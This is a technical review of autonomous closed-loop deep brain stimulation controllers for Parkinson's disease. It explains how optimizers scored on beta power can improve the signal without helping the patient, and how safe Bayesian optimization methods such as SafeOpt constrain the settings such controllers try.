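# Safe exploration and independent outcome measures as safeguards for autonomous neural controllers

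## Closed-loop neural controllers and how a sensed signal can be gamed

A neural controller senses activity in the nervous system and sets electrical stimulation in response. It is autonomous when it also changes its own settings, or the rule behind them, to improve a score. Stimulation acts on the same tissue that produces the sensed signal, so a controller scored on that signal may improve its score without helping the patient. Three kinds of safeguard might prevent this: search methods that try only settings that appear safe from the data so far, limits on how far a learned rule may move from one that clinicians trust, and scores based on the patient's condition instead of the signal.

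Much of what researchers know about such controllers in people comes from deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine-producing neurons die and movement becomes slow, stiff and often tremulous. A surgeon places thin leads in one of two deep brain structures that help to control movement, the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus, and a pulse generator in the chest sends electrical pulses through them. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of DBS devices implanted for all conditions at 300,000 or more. Conventional DBS is open-loop. A clinician sets the strength, frequency and width of the pulses, and the device delivers them unchanged until somebody alters the settings, whether the patient is asleep, walking or waiting for the next dose of medication to work. Closed-loop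 DBS adjusts the pulses in real time using a physiological signal.

### The parts of the loop

A closed-loop controller for deep brain stimulation (DBS) can stimulate and record through the same lead, which carries several metal contacts. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a controller in four patients in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*. On each lead, one contact delivered the pulses and the two contacts next to it sensed.

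Those neighbours record the sensed signal, the local field potential, which is the summed voltage of many nearby neurons. The implant splits this signal into frequencies and measures the strength of one band, usually beta (roughly 13–30 Hz). Beta power accompanies slowness and rigidity, and it falls when medication or effective stimulation improves movement. The handbook chapter *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* (2026) gives this relationship as the reason beta power can serve as a running measure of the patient's state.

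The controller turns the reading into a stimulation setting, most often an amplitude in milliamps, and the pulse generator delivers pulses at that setting. The pulses change how the neurons around the lead fire, which changes the field potential that the sensing contacts record. The controller then uses the new reading to choose the next setting.

### Three levels of autonomy

Controllers differ in how much they can change without a clinician. A controller with a fixed threshold rule can change only the amplitude. The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued when it approved the adaptive feature of Medtronic's Percept implants, describes two such rules. Under the single-threshold rule, the device raises the amplitude while the signal is above the threshold and lowers it while the signal is below. Under the dual-threshold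 rule, it raises the amplitude while the signal is above the upper threshold, lowers it while the signal is below the lower one, and holds it steady in between.

*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions that ran at very different speeds in ADAPT-PD, the multicentre trial of the Medtronic system. Single-threshold control suppressed bursts of beta activity longer than half a second, while dual-threshold control updated every 2.5 to 5 minutes and followed the slow swings caused by medication. According to the paper, the dual thresholds are typically set a fifth of the signal's range in from either end, so a patient whose signal runs from 1.0 to 2.0 microvolts would have thresholds at 1.2 and 1.8.

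Humans do all the tuning here. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) programmed eight patients' devices with the dual-threshold rule, and according to Fleeting and colleagues, each patient needed an average of seven adjustment sessions. The amplitude then varied within a range of only about 0.6 milliamps. Clinicians and manufacturers call this "adaptive" DBS, and Monje, Karl and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease*, treat the word as a near-synonym of "closed-loop". "Adaptive" describes the stimulation, which varies while the rule stays as the clinician set it. Such a device is therefore a neural controller but not an autonomous one.

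Threshold rules are in routine clinical use. Medtronic has sold the feature in Japan since May 2020 and in Europe since January 2025, and the FDA approved it on 20 February 2025. A second manufacturer, Newronika (2026), announced European certification of its adaptive system in July 2026, though the device remains investigational in the United States. Parkinson's disease is the only condition for which the FDA has approved adaptive DBS. But Koeglsperger and colleagues describe clinical uptake as at an early stage. Tens of thousands of patients have sensing-capable Medtronic implants, but that number doesn't measure adaptive use, because an implant can record the signal without acting on it.

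Automatic tuning goes further by letting an algorithm choose the settings. Some of this has reached the clinic as advice to clinicians. Medtronic (2025) announced approval of an Electrode Identifier alongside the adaptive feature. The software locates the relevant brain signals along the lead, and the clinician decides where to stimulate. *Probabilistic mapping of the antiparkinsonian effects of pallidal deep brain stimulation* (2025) cites a trial in which settings chosen by an algorithm were non-inferior to those chosen by the clinician.

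Tuning with no person in between is still at the research stage. A common method is Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting to test. Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues applied it to rats in *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (2025). Optimization requires an objective function, a number to maximize. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (2025) notes that there is no standard objective function for clinical evaluation, and reports that some groups have patients compare each setting with the previous one.

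A learned policy replaces the rule itself. A policy is a function from the sensed state of the patient to a stimulation setting, and reinforcement learning adjusts that function to raise the expected total of a reward *r* over time:

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *γ*, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, gives later rewards less weight. In learned DBS controllers, according to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026), the state consists of features of the field potential such as beta power, the actions are changes of amplitude, frequency or pulse width, and the reward balances symptom relief against energy use.

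Most of this work runs on simulated brains, however, and a simulated brain has no symptoms to relieve, so a neural measure tends to take their place. Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, present an algorithm that tunes frequency and amplitude together in a computational model, and they judge it by how well it suppresses beta activity and how little power it uses. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) measures "brain health" by beta power outright. The simplest reward of this sort would be

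*r* = −*B* − *λE*

with *B* the beta power, *E* the stimulation energy and *λ* the price of energy. No term in it refers to the patient. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* also envisages the trained agent making small adjustments to itself inside each patient, with no further tuning from a neurologist, which would make it autonomous in the full sense.

Learned policies have rarely been tested in patients. Gao and colleagues tested theirs on a research-only device at monthly clinic visits. Between visits they retrained the policy on recorded data, estimated how each candidate would perform, and took only the most promising into the next session. They report that the learned controller matched continuous stimulation on symptoms and used significantly less energy. The field potential is available at every time step, whereas the test of slowness, the patient's rating from 1 to 10 and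 the smartwatch tremor score each arrive once, at the end of a session. Gao and colleagues designed their evaluation method to model those late scores, but anyone who trains a policy on patients will still have far more data on the neural signal than on how the patient is doing.

Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, list other obstacles: the amount of data needed for learning, unstable exploration, and the limited computing power of an implant. Koeglsperger and colleagues place automated tuning among the field's later research priorities and AI-driven control among its long-term goals.

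Hardware may delay greater autonomy for less time than that ordering suggests, because a modest increase in autonomy can require only a software update. Medtronic's adaptive feature was already in patients' implants but disabled, and the FDA's approval allowed clinicians to turn it on without physically changing the device. *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* (2026) describes a research-only control program running on a stimulator already certified for sale in Europe.

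### Stimulation acts on the source of the signal

Ordinary measurement has little effect on the thing being measured, and this is also true of some brain implants. Speech neuroprostheses turn activity in the cortex into text or a synthetic voice, and Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026) point out in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* that these devices have no stimulation pathway back to the user. A decoding error therefore produces the wrong word without sending current into the tissue that the device is reading.

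A thermostat is a closer comparison, since the heater changes the reading that controls it. But that reading is nearly what people want, a warm room. If the heater is directly under the thermostat's sensor, the reading will be perfect while the room stays cold. A DBS lead has roughly this geometry, with the sensing contacts next to the stimulating one. Beta power is also a less direct measure of what a patient wants than air temperature is of comfort.

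Beta power is a proxy, a measurement that a controller optimizes in place of the outcome that matters. An outcome measure records the patient's condition or function, for example through tremor, a timed task, a clinician's rating or a diary. *S*(*θ*) is the score that a controller receives at settings *θ*, and *Y*(*θ*) is the patient's true condition, with higher values better for both. Gaming is a change of settings that raises *S* without raising *Y*. This definition does not require the controller to intend the gaming or represent how it works, so even a fixed threshold rule can game the signal by holding it between the thresholds without improving the patient's condition.

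Gaming is more likely when a controller searches over many settings. A rule that adjusts only amplitude, over a range of 0.6 milliamps, has few ways to improve the sensed signal without helping the patient. An optimizer that can also vary frequency, pulse width and contact will try many combinations and keep whichever score best, including any that don't benefit the patient.

The score can rise without benefit by four routes:

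- Beta power is an imperfect correlate of the disease, a weak guide to tremor for instance, so a controller can lower it and leave a troublesome symptom where it was.
- The reading can contain an artefact, from the heartbeat, from movement or from the stimulation itself, and a change in the artefact moves the score with no change in the brain rhythm.
- Stimulation can suppress the rhythm near the electrode while the process that impairs movement carries on.
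- Where the score rests on a person's rating, stimulation can change the person who gives it, a possibility that is easier to credit since, as Fleeting and colleagues report, closed-loop stimulation made nine patients more averse to risk in a card game.

Tampering is a form of gaming in which the controller changes the process that produces its feedback, such as the sensor or the judgement of the person giving a rating. Exploiting an imperfect correlate does not involve tampering. Artefacts, local suppression and altered judgement count as tampering when the controller's own stimulation causes them. In most machines, a controller would have to reach a separate part to interfere with its sensor. In DBS, every therapeutic pulse already reaches the source of the signal, so tampering and treatment use the same action, and a fall in beta power does not by itself distinguish them.

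### Physical safety is a different property

In existing devices, the clinician must set upper and lower amplitude limits that are safe for the individual patient, and the adaptive rule works only between them. Patients can also pause adaptive control from a handset, which returns them to a fixed level that the clinician has programmed. Fleeting and colleagues recommend the automated external defibrillator as a model because it combines a separate check on signal quality with independent hardware limits on the energy it can deliver.

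These measures mostly concern what the current does to the body. The check on signal quality could also catch some artefacts, but an amplitude limit does not affect whether the score reflects the patient's symptoms. The system in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* measured power in a band 5 Hz wide around a chosen frequency. Suppose that an optimizer tries to reduce power in such a band, and that at one permitted combination of settings the patient's beta rhythm drifts just outside it. The measured power would drop, and the optimizer would settle on those settings with an excellent score. The current would be within its limits and the tissue unharmed, but the patient would still move as slowly as before.

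Harm can also occur without gaming. For example, strong stimulation can relieve slowness but impair speech. A method that keeps a controller physically safe therefore does not necessarily prevent it from gaming its sensed signal, so each safeguard has to be checked for whether it does. The answer depends largely on which measurement the safeguard constrains. A guarantee about current protects tissue, but a guarantee about beta power protects the patient only to the extent that beta power tracks the patient's condition.

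## How neural signals come apart from the patient's condition

Across patients, beta power explains about 17–20% of the variation in motor symptom severity, according to the review by Koeglsperger and colleagues, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.41 to 0.45. If severity and beta power were both normally distributed, a clinician who ranked two patients by beta power alone would put them in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

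A controller has an easier task than comparing severity between patients, because it only has to track changes within one patient. The absolute level of beta power depends partly on factors that have little to do with severity and don't change from hour to hour, such as the position of the lead. Beta power could therefore follow one patient's medication cycle closely even if it is a poor measure of which patients have more severe symptoms. Koeglsperger and colleagues caution that the group figure does not directly reflect the moment-to-moment changes that adaptive stimulation uses.

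Even a close match within one patient may not survive optimization. As a rough model, the measured beta power *B* at settings *θ* has three parts:

*B*(*θ*) = *D*(*θ*) + *L*(*θ*) + *A*(*θ*)

*D* reflects the process that impairs movement, *L* is any further change that stimulation makes to the rhythm near the electrode, and *A* is artefact. When a dose of medication wears off while the settings stay fixed, most of the change in the reading comes from *D*, so the reading tracks the patient's condition. A controller that changes *θ* can lower the reading through any of the three terms, but only a fall in *D* helps the patient. A correlation recorded at fixed settings provides almost no information about *L* and *A*.

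### Symptoms that beta power misses

Beta power tracks tremor poorly, and Koeglsperger and colleagues describe beta power's links with mood, cognition and sleep as limited and inconsistent. A controller scored on beta power alone therefore gets little or no information about several things that matter to patients.

*Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* (Falciglia, Caffi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this in one of four patients with Newronika implants. These implants deliver a minimum current when beta power is at or below a lower threshold, a maximum current when it is at or above an upper one, and a proportional current in between. The patient's tremor reappeared when the device lowered the current towards its minimum in response to low beta power, and the patient eventually went back to constant stimulation because it suppressed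 the tremor better. The device was working as designed, since its rule treats low beta power as a sign that the patient needs little stimulation. This is only one case, and Koeglsperger and colleagues note that patients with tremor did no worse than others in recent trials of adaptive stimulation.

Beta power is also an incomplete guide to which contacts clinicians use for stimulation. Behnke, Peach and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power*, compared the eight contacts on each lead. The contact with the most beta power was in therapeutic use in 45–53% of hemispheres, depending on the visit, compared with about a third of all contacts, so beta power carried information about where to stimulate. Where clinicians used other contacts, Behnke and colleagues suggest that tremor and side effects may explain some of the decisions,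 and that clinicians may not have tested every contact.

### Missing and drifting signals

Some patients have no clear beta rhythm to sense. In the ADAPT-PD trial, 65.2% of patients had raised activity between 8 and 30 Hz on both sides of the brain. Koeglsperger and colleagues compare this with detection rates of 78–95% in other studies of patients off medication, and 47.25% in a study that recorded 91 patients during surgery. The studies defined the band differently, and inserting a lead temporarily suppresses the rhythm, so recordings made during surgery probably underestimate it. Researchers have not agreed how much beta activity a patient needs before a controller can rely on it. This matters more for an optimizer than for a clinician, because a clinician can disregard a flat spectrum, while an optimizer will still find a setting with the lowest reading.

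In patients who have a beta rhythm, its power changes after surgery. Behnke and colleagues followed 33 patients for up to 44 months after surgery, making recordings of about 20 seconds at rest, without medication or stimulation. Just after surgery, power at the largest beta peak averaged 13% of its level three months later. After that, power was broadly stable.

The frequency of the peak was less stable. A shift of more than 5 Hz moves the peak out of the narrow band that an adaptive device usually tracks. The largest peak shifted that far or vanished in 57% of hemispheres between surgery and three months, in 27–33% between three and twelve months, depending on the subgroup, and in 29% after that. Some patients have two beta peaks, and which of them is larger can change between visits. Between the last two recording sessions, only 12% of peaks above 21 Hz shifted or vanished, compared with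 58% of peaks at lower frequencies.

When a peak leaves the monitored band, the reading falls and a threshold device lowers the current. A learning controller also treats the fall as an effect of the settings it was testing at the time. If it tries a new pulse width in the same week that the patient's peak moves by 6 Hz, the new pulse width will get an excellent score even though it didn't cause the fall.

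Falciglia and colleagues found drift over days as well. After every recalibration in their four patients, the daily distribution of beta power moved away from the thresholds that clinicians had set. Patients then spent long periods on minimal, ineffective stimulation if it had moved down, or on maximal stimulation if it had moved up. Linear methods predicted these shifts poorly, so the team trained a neural network for each patient to forecast the distribution up to six days ahead. The average error was below 10% for the distribution's 10th and 90th percentiles, which the team used as proxies for the two thresholds.

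The team intends these forecasts to support frequent recalibration, together with a neurologist's assessment. The neurologist is important because a device that reset its thresholds to the 10th and 90th percentiles on its own could fail to respond to worsening disease. If beta power rose as the disease worsened, the thresholds would rise too, and the patient would receive the same mix of currents as before. Recalibrating against the signal's own history keeps the current varying, but it can't tell whether the patient or the sensor has changed.

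### Why the lowest beta power is not the healthiest

Healthy brains also produce beta rhythms. In the motor system, beta power falls before and during a movement, rises again afterwards, and is relatively high while a person holds still. Falciglia and colleagues describe beta activity in these circuits as crucial for normal motor and non-motor behaviour, and they give its role in ordinary tasks as one reason thresholds are hard to set.

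Parkinson's disease is marked by excess beta activity, much of it in long bursts. Silvi, D'Onofrio and colleagues (2026) write in *Real-Time ECG Artifact Removal for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* that pathological bursts last between 200 and 1,000 milliseconds, and that a controller working in 400-millisecond windows can target them while preserving normal activity. Average beta power includes both normal and pathological activity, so a controller scored on it gets the same credit for removing a normal burst as for removing the same amount of pathological activity.

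The simulated brain used by Gupta and colleagues has both a healthy and a parkinsonian state, so a controller's result can be compared with a healthy level. Beta power was 348,000 units in the healthy state and 896,000 in the parkinsonian state. Constant stimulation lowered it to 361,000, and a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning lowered it to 336,000. The bandit algorithm that Gupta and colleagues propose lowered it to 189,951, which is 45% below the healthy level. They count this as the best suppression of the three, although it is the furthest from the healthy value.

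The model does not simulate movement, so it is unknown whether a person with that much suppression would be impaired. The right floor for a real patient is also hard to find, because surgeons don't put leads in the deep brain structures of healthy people, and a patient's first recording comes years after the disease began.

### How artefacts enter the reading

Silvi and colleagues explain that recordings used for control typically pick up the heart's electrical activity because they measure the voltage between the lead and the implant's metal case in the chest, a path that spans the thorax. The main spike of each heartbeat lasts 150 to 200 milliseconds, and much of its energy falls in the beta band. In their patients, the heartbeat artefact typically had between a tenth and about three times the power of the neural signal.

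Software can remove much of this heartbeat artefact, but an implant must do it quickly, because current devices update the reading every 100 milliseconds. Silvi and colleagues tested four methods on recordings from patients and on clean signals with real heartbeats added in known amounts. The method they recommend builds an average heartbeat waveform and subtracts it at each beat. It took about 10 milliseconds in nearly all cases and kept beta power within 12% of its true value at realistic levels of contamination. A more aggressive method removed more of the artefact when contamination was extreme, but it took over 90 milliseconds and damaged the neural signal when contamination was moderate.

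A 12% error in measured beta power may be tolerable for a threshold rule but too large for an optimizer that ranks settings. If two settings produce the same true beta power, but the measurement is 12% too low for the first and 12% too high for the second, the first could appear better because its measured beta power is 21% lower. Testing both settings again will expose the mistake if the error is random, but will reproduce it if the error depends on the settings.

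Stimulation artefacts can depend on the settings in this way. The Percept implant samples the signal 250 times a second, and any frequency above half that rate that reaches the sampler appears in the recording as a lower one (aliasing). Pulses at 135 Hz also produce energy at twice that frequency, 270 Hz, which would appear at 20 Hz, in the middle of the beta band. Pulses at 125 Hz produce energy at 250 Hz, which would appear at zero. The implant filters out high frequencies before it samples, so the effect may be small, but Koeglsperger and colleagues list stimulation among the sources that can alias into clinically relevant bands. If some of that energy got through, an optimizer choosing between 125 and 135 Hz would choose 125 Hz even if both were equally good for the patient.

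Movement is a more troubling source of distortion because the treatment is also meant to restore it. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that movement, tremor and dyskinesia (the involuntary writhing that medication can cause) all distort the measured spectrum. When movement adds power to the beta band, a setting that leaves the patient sitting still will score better than one that gets the patient walking. Existing implants protect the signal with amplitude limits, smoothing and short lockout periods, but Koeglsperger and colleagues judge these insufficient against movement artefacts. Smoothing averages out random errors but does not remove a constant bias.

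Searching over many settings magnifies the effect of these biases. The bandit algorithm in Gupta and colleagues chose among 31 combinations of frequency and amplitude. Suppose all 31 were equally good for the patient, but artefacts biased each setting's beta power reading by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 5% of the reading. The algorithm would then choose the setting whose bias lowered the reading most, and that reading would be about 10% too low on average. The error would grow with the number of settings.

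Sensing a different rhythm would not solve this problem. Some researchers control stimulation with gamma activity, at roughly 60–90 Hz. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite a blinded crossover study in which gamma activity tracked the effect of medication more accurately than subthalamic beta power did. But stimulation had entrained the gamma rhythm in that study, meaning the rhythm had locked to the pulses, typically at half their frequency. A controller that can change the pulse frequency can therefore alter this signal directly.

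### What learning controllers are rewarded for

Three recent controllers differ in how strongly their rewards push towards very low beta power. The first, SEA-DBS, comes from the July 2025 paper by Ravivarapu and colleagues. At each step it either delivers a pulse or does not, and its reward depends on the recent average of beta power, *B*:

*r* = (10(*B* − 0.35))² if *B* is below 0.35

*r* = −(10(*B* − 0.35))² otherwise

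The reward is 1 when beta power is 0.1 below the threshold and 4 when it is 0.2 below. For a fixed stimulation current, the table compares this reward with one that is flat below the same threshold. *R* is a constant, and *κ* sets the size of the penalty above the threshold.

| Beta power | SEA-DBS reward | Flat reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −1 | −0.1*κ* |
| 0.35 | 0 | *R* |
| 0.25 | 1 | *R* |
| 0.15 | 4 | *R* |
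| 0.05 | 9 | *R* |

Under the SEA-DBS formula, the first 0.1 of suppression below the threshold adds 1 to the reward, the next 0.1 adds 3, and the next adds 5. The incentive to suppress beta power further grows as it approaches zero, where the reward reaches its maximum of 12.25. The squared term also rewards instability. A controller that held a patient's beta power steady at 0.2 would earn 2.25 per step, while one that let it alternate slowly between 0.05 and 0.35 would earn 4.5 on average.

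Ravivarapu and colleagues say the reward discourages unnecessary stimulation, but its formula has no term for stimulation. They also add a second network that speeds up learning by predicting the reward. This network learns from the same beta-based reward, so it provides no new information about the patient.

Their trained controller did not reach the extremes that the formula rewards. Its best average reward was 0.23, which a steady beta power of about 0.30 would produce. The simulated circuit and the choice of actions may have kept it from going further. The beta reading is also open to doubt because each training episode simulated only 60 milliseconds of brain activity, less than one full cycle of a 13 Hz rhythm. Gupta and colleagues found in their own model that recordings shorter than 500 milliseconds were too unreliable to distinguish a better setting from a worse one.

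The bandit that Gupta and colleagues presented in January 2026 has a linear reward:

*r* = −0.7*B* + 0.1*Q* − 0.2*I*

*Q* is 1 when no current is flowing and 0 otherwise, *I* is the average strength of the current, and the formula scales every term to lie between 0 and 1. Here the incentive to lower beta power stays the same however far it falls. Lowering *B* by 0.1 always adds 0.07 to the reward, which is enough to offset raising *I* by 0.3. This helps explain why the bandit settled so far below the healthy value. The design lets the patient intervene. In one simulated test, a user reported discomfort with the chosen setting, and the algorithm discarded it and settled on the next best within 36 one-second rounds. This feedback would help the algorithm avoid side effects that the patient notices, but not settings that feel fine and do nothing.

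The flat reward in the table is a simplified version of one from June 2026. Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, trained a spiking neural network, which communicates in brief pulses as neurons do, to adjust frequency, pulse width and amplitude. Their reward is:

*r* = −*κ*(*B* − *τ*) if *B* is above *τ*

*r* = *R*[(1 − *α*) + *α*(1 − *E*/*E*ₘₐₓ)] otherwise

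*τ* is the threshold, *E* is the stimulation energy, *E*ₘₐₓ is its cap in the formula, and *α* is the weight given to energy. Once beta power is below the threshold, only using less energy can raise the reward, because reducing beta power further has no effect on it.

The controller suppressed beta power far below the threshold, even though deeper suppression earned no direct reward. In a simulation that alternated between healthy and parkinsonian states, it held beta power at an average of 46 during the parkinsonian periods, against a threshold of 150, while delivering 80% less charge than constant stimulation. A conventional dual-threshold rule held beta power at 143. The jump in reward at the threshold may partly explain the controller's wide margin, because a controller that keeps beta power just below the threshold risks a penalty at every fluctuation. Preventing such deep suppression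 would take a penalty for beta power that is too low, which requires an estimate of the patient's healthy level.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave the same reward to two other kinds of network. One turned the amplitude down to its minimum and left beta power unsuppressed. The other held frequency, pulse width and amplitude at their maximum values and used 50.6% more energy than constant stimulation. Neither result is a clear case of gaming, because both networks scored poorly. But the maximum-stimulation policy suppressed beta power, so it might have scored well under a reward without an energy term, such as the SEA-DBS formula. That score would not have reflected the side effects that stimulation this strong could cause in a patient.

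All three teams tested their controllers in computational models of the brain, and none measured a clinical outcome, though the papers' wording can suggest otherwise. Ravivarapu and colleagues present their beta power and reward curves as evidence of "optimizing clinical outcomes", Gupta and colleagues use beta power to compare "patient outcomes", and Nguyen and colleagues describe a reduction in power between 7 and 35 Hz as "therapeutic efficacy". Nguyen and colleagues add that this reduction was spread across the band rather than a suppression of a distinct beta peak. These results show that the algorithms can lower a simulated signal, sometimes with little energy, but not whether movement would improve as the signal fell.

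Gupta and colleagues had a partial check available. Their model can count how often cells in the thalamus, a relay station for signals to the cortex, fail to respond correctly to an incoming pulse. This error count is a more direct measure of function than beta power, though no current implant can measure it. The paper shows one thalamic cell firing normally again under the bandit's stimulation, but it compares the controllers only on beta power and stimulation strength. Reporting the error count for each controller would have been an easy way to test whether the additional suppression had any benefit.

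### Whether gaming has happened outside simulation

None of these studies documents a learning controller that gamed a neural signal in an animal or a patient, though other studies may. The closest case is the patient whose tremor returned when a Newronika device lowered the current. That device followed a fixed rule, so the neural signal failed as a proxy without an optimizer exploiting it.

No case of gaming has been documented, but that is weak evidence that gaming is rare. Observing it requires an experiment that combines a controller searching for a better neural score with a separate measure of how the patient is doing. The simulation studies lack the separate measure. Trials of commercial adaptive devices include one, but clinicians do the tuning. The offline-learning trial by Gao and colleagues combined a learned policy with measurements of symptoms, but in only four patients. Even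 if gaming had affected none of them, a true rate of just over one in two would still be compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

Gaming would also be hard to recognize in a study not designed to detect it. Beta power would fall as intended, and a patient who failed to improve would look like one of the many who respond less well to stimulation. Falciglia and colleagues could identify the problem in their patient because tremor is visible and the patient could compare adaptive with constant stimulation. If a controller improved its score while slightly worsening mood or sleep, the harm would be much harder to notice.

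## How safe Bayesian optimization works

Bayesian optimization suits problems where each test takes a lot of time or resources, such as trying one more stimulation setting on a patient. It also needs little information about the controller. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the controller has adjustable parameters and that these affect some measurable score, so an engineer can tune a proprietary controller without knowing its control law. The designer chooses a formula that calculates the score from recorded inputs and outputs, and the method optimizes the score equally well whether the formula reflects the patient's condition or mostly reflects the sensor.

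Safe Bayesian optimization has three parts: a model that predicts the response at each setting, a rule for choosing the next test, and a safety rule that restricts the choice.

### Predicting the response at untested settings

Most versions model the unknown scores with a Gaussian process, which treats the scores at different settings as random variables with a joint normal distribution. The user supplies a prior mean, usually zero, and a kernel *k*(*θ*, *θ*′), which gives the covariance between the scores at two settings. The kernel is usually larger for settings that are closer together, so a result at 2.0 mA is strong evidence about the score at 2.1 mA and weak evidence about the score at 4.0 mA.

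After some tests with results **y**, the predicted mean and variance at a setting *θ* are:

*μ*(*θ*) = **k**ᵀ(**K** + *s*²**I**)⁻¹**y**

*σ*²(*θ*) = *k*(*θ*, *θ*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + *s*²**I**)⁻¹**k**

**K** contains the covariances among the tested settings, **k** contains those between *θ* and each tested setting, **I** is the identity matrix, and *s*² is the variance of the measurement noise. The results **y** appear only in the mean, so with a fixed kernel, the model's uncertainty depends on which settings were tested and not on the results. A strange reading caused by an artefact therefore shifts the prediction without increasing the uncertainty.

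Suppose amplitude is the only adjustable setting, and a safety score *g* rates how well the patient tolerates stimulation, with higher scores meaning better tolerance. Before any test, the model predicts a score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 at every amplitude. The covariance between the scores at two amplitudes *d* milliamps apart is exp(−*d*²/2), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. One test at 2.0 mA gives a score of 0.8. The table shows the predictions after this test, with bounds two standard deviations above and below the mean.

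| Amplitude (mA) | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 2.3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.37 |
| 2.8 | 0.58 | 0.69 | −0.81 | 1.96 |
| 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.93 | −1.56 | 2.15 |
| 4.0 | 0.11 | 0.99 | −1.87 | 2.09 |

### Choosing the next setting

An acquisition rule uses these predictions to choose the next setting to test. A common rule picks the setting with the highest upper bound, *μ*(*θ*) + *βσ*(*θ*), where the multiplier *β* (unrelated to beta power) controls how much the rule favours uncertain settings. A setting can have a high upper bound because its predicted score is good or because the prediction is uncertain. Testing it either confirms that the setting is good or reduces the uncertainty, and repeated tests eventually find the best setting.

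If the score in the example were also the objective, this rule would next test about 3.4 mA or, equally, 0.6 mA. The predicted score at 3.4 mA is only 0.30 and could be as low as −1.56. Jumping to 3.4 mA may be fine in a simulation, but in a patient it is a large increase in current based on one measurement.

Constrained Bayesian optimization may not prevent the jump, because it searches for a final setting that meets the limits but can violate them during the search. That is acceptable when a violation only wastes an experiment. Safe Bayesian optimization applies the limits to every test, for problems where the violation itself does harm.

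### Certifying settings as safe

SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, uses the lower bound in place of the upper one:

*ℓ*(*θ*) = *μ*(*θ*) − *βσ*(*θ*)

The user provides a threshold *h*, which is the lowest acceptable score, and a maximum slope *m*, which is the most the score can change per unit of the setting. Mathematicians call *m* a Lipschitz constant. If *θ* is already in the safe set, SafeOpt adds any setting *θ*′ that satisfies:

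*ℓ*(*θ*) − *m*|*θ* − *θ*′| ≥ *h*

In the example, the score at 2.0 mA has a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. With *β* = 2, the lower bound is 0.6. If the threshold is 0.2 and the score can fall by at most 0.5 per milliamp in either direction, the current would have to change by at least 0.8 mA for the score to drop from 0.6 to 0.2. SafeOpt therefore certifies settings from 1.2 to 2.8 mA as safe.

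SafeOpt then chooses its next test from two groups within the safe set. Potential maximizers are settings whose upper bound on the objective is at least as high as the highest lower bound, so any of them could be the best. Potential expanders are settings where a good enough result would add new settings to the safe set. SafeOpt tests the setting in either group with the widest gap between its bounds. Here that would be one of the edges, 1.2 or 2.8 mA.

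Suppose the algorithm tests 2.8 mA and the model's estimate of the score there becomes 0.7, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lower bound is then 0.5, and the safe set extends to 3.4 mA. If the estimate is 0.45 instead, the lower bound is 0.25 and the safe set reaches only 2.9 mA, so the steps shrink as the score approaches the threshold.

The certification of 2.8 mA in the first step depended entirely on the assumed slope, because the Gaussian process's own lower bound there was −0.81. If the score could actually fall by 1.0 per milliamp, it might have been as low as −0.2 at 2.8 mA. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, warn that a wrong slope can lead to unsafe tests or needless caution. Their practical version omits the slope and certifies a setting only if the model's own lower bound there is above the threshold. In the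 example, that rule would certify settings only up to about 2.27 mA. The rule still depends on an assumption about how fast the score changes, which is now built into the kernel.

### Separating the constraint from the objective

In the original SafeOpt, the objective and the safety score are the same function, and a setting is safe if its objective value exceeds the threshold. This makes sense when the objective is something like the patient's comfort, since a low value is itself the harm. But if the objective is to lower beta power, SafeOpt provides no protection against gaming. A setting that moved the beta peak out of the monitored band would score as both the best and the safest, and SafeOpt would use that misleading score to certify neighbouring settings as safe.

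Berkenkamp and colleagues separated the two because performance and safety often conflict. A robot's shortest path may pass close to an obstacle, for example, and strong stimulation can suppress beta power while impairing speech. Their algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, solves:

maximize *S*(*θ*) subject to *gᵢ*(*θ*) ≥ *hᵢ* for every constraint *i*

Here *S* is the score that the controller optimizes, and each *gᵢ* is a separate safety measurement with its own threshold. The algorithm models all of these functions and measures each one at every test. A setting enters the safe set only if the algorithm can certify that it meets every constraint. If the algorithm can certify amplitudes up to 2.8 mA for the tolerability rating and up to 2.5 mA for a speech test, the limit is 2.5 mA. The algorithm does not need to model a fixed limit on current, because the designer can exclude settings above it before the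 search begins.

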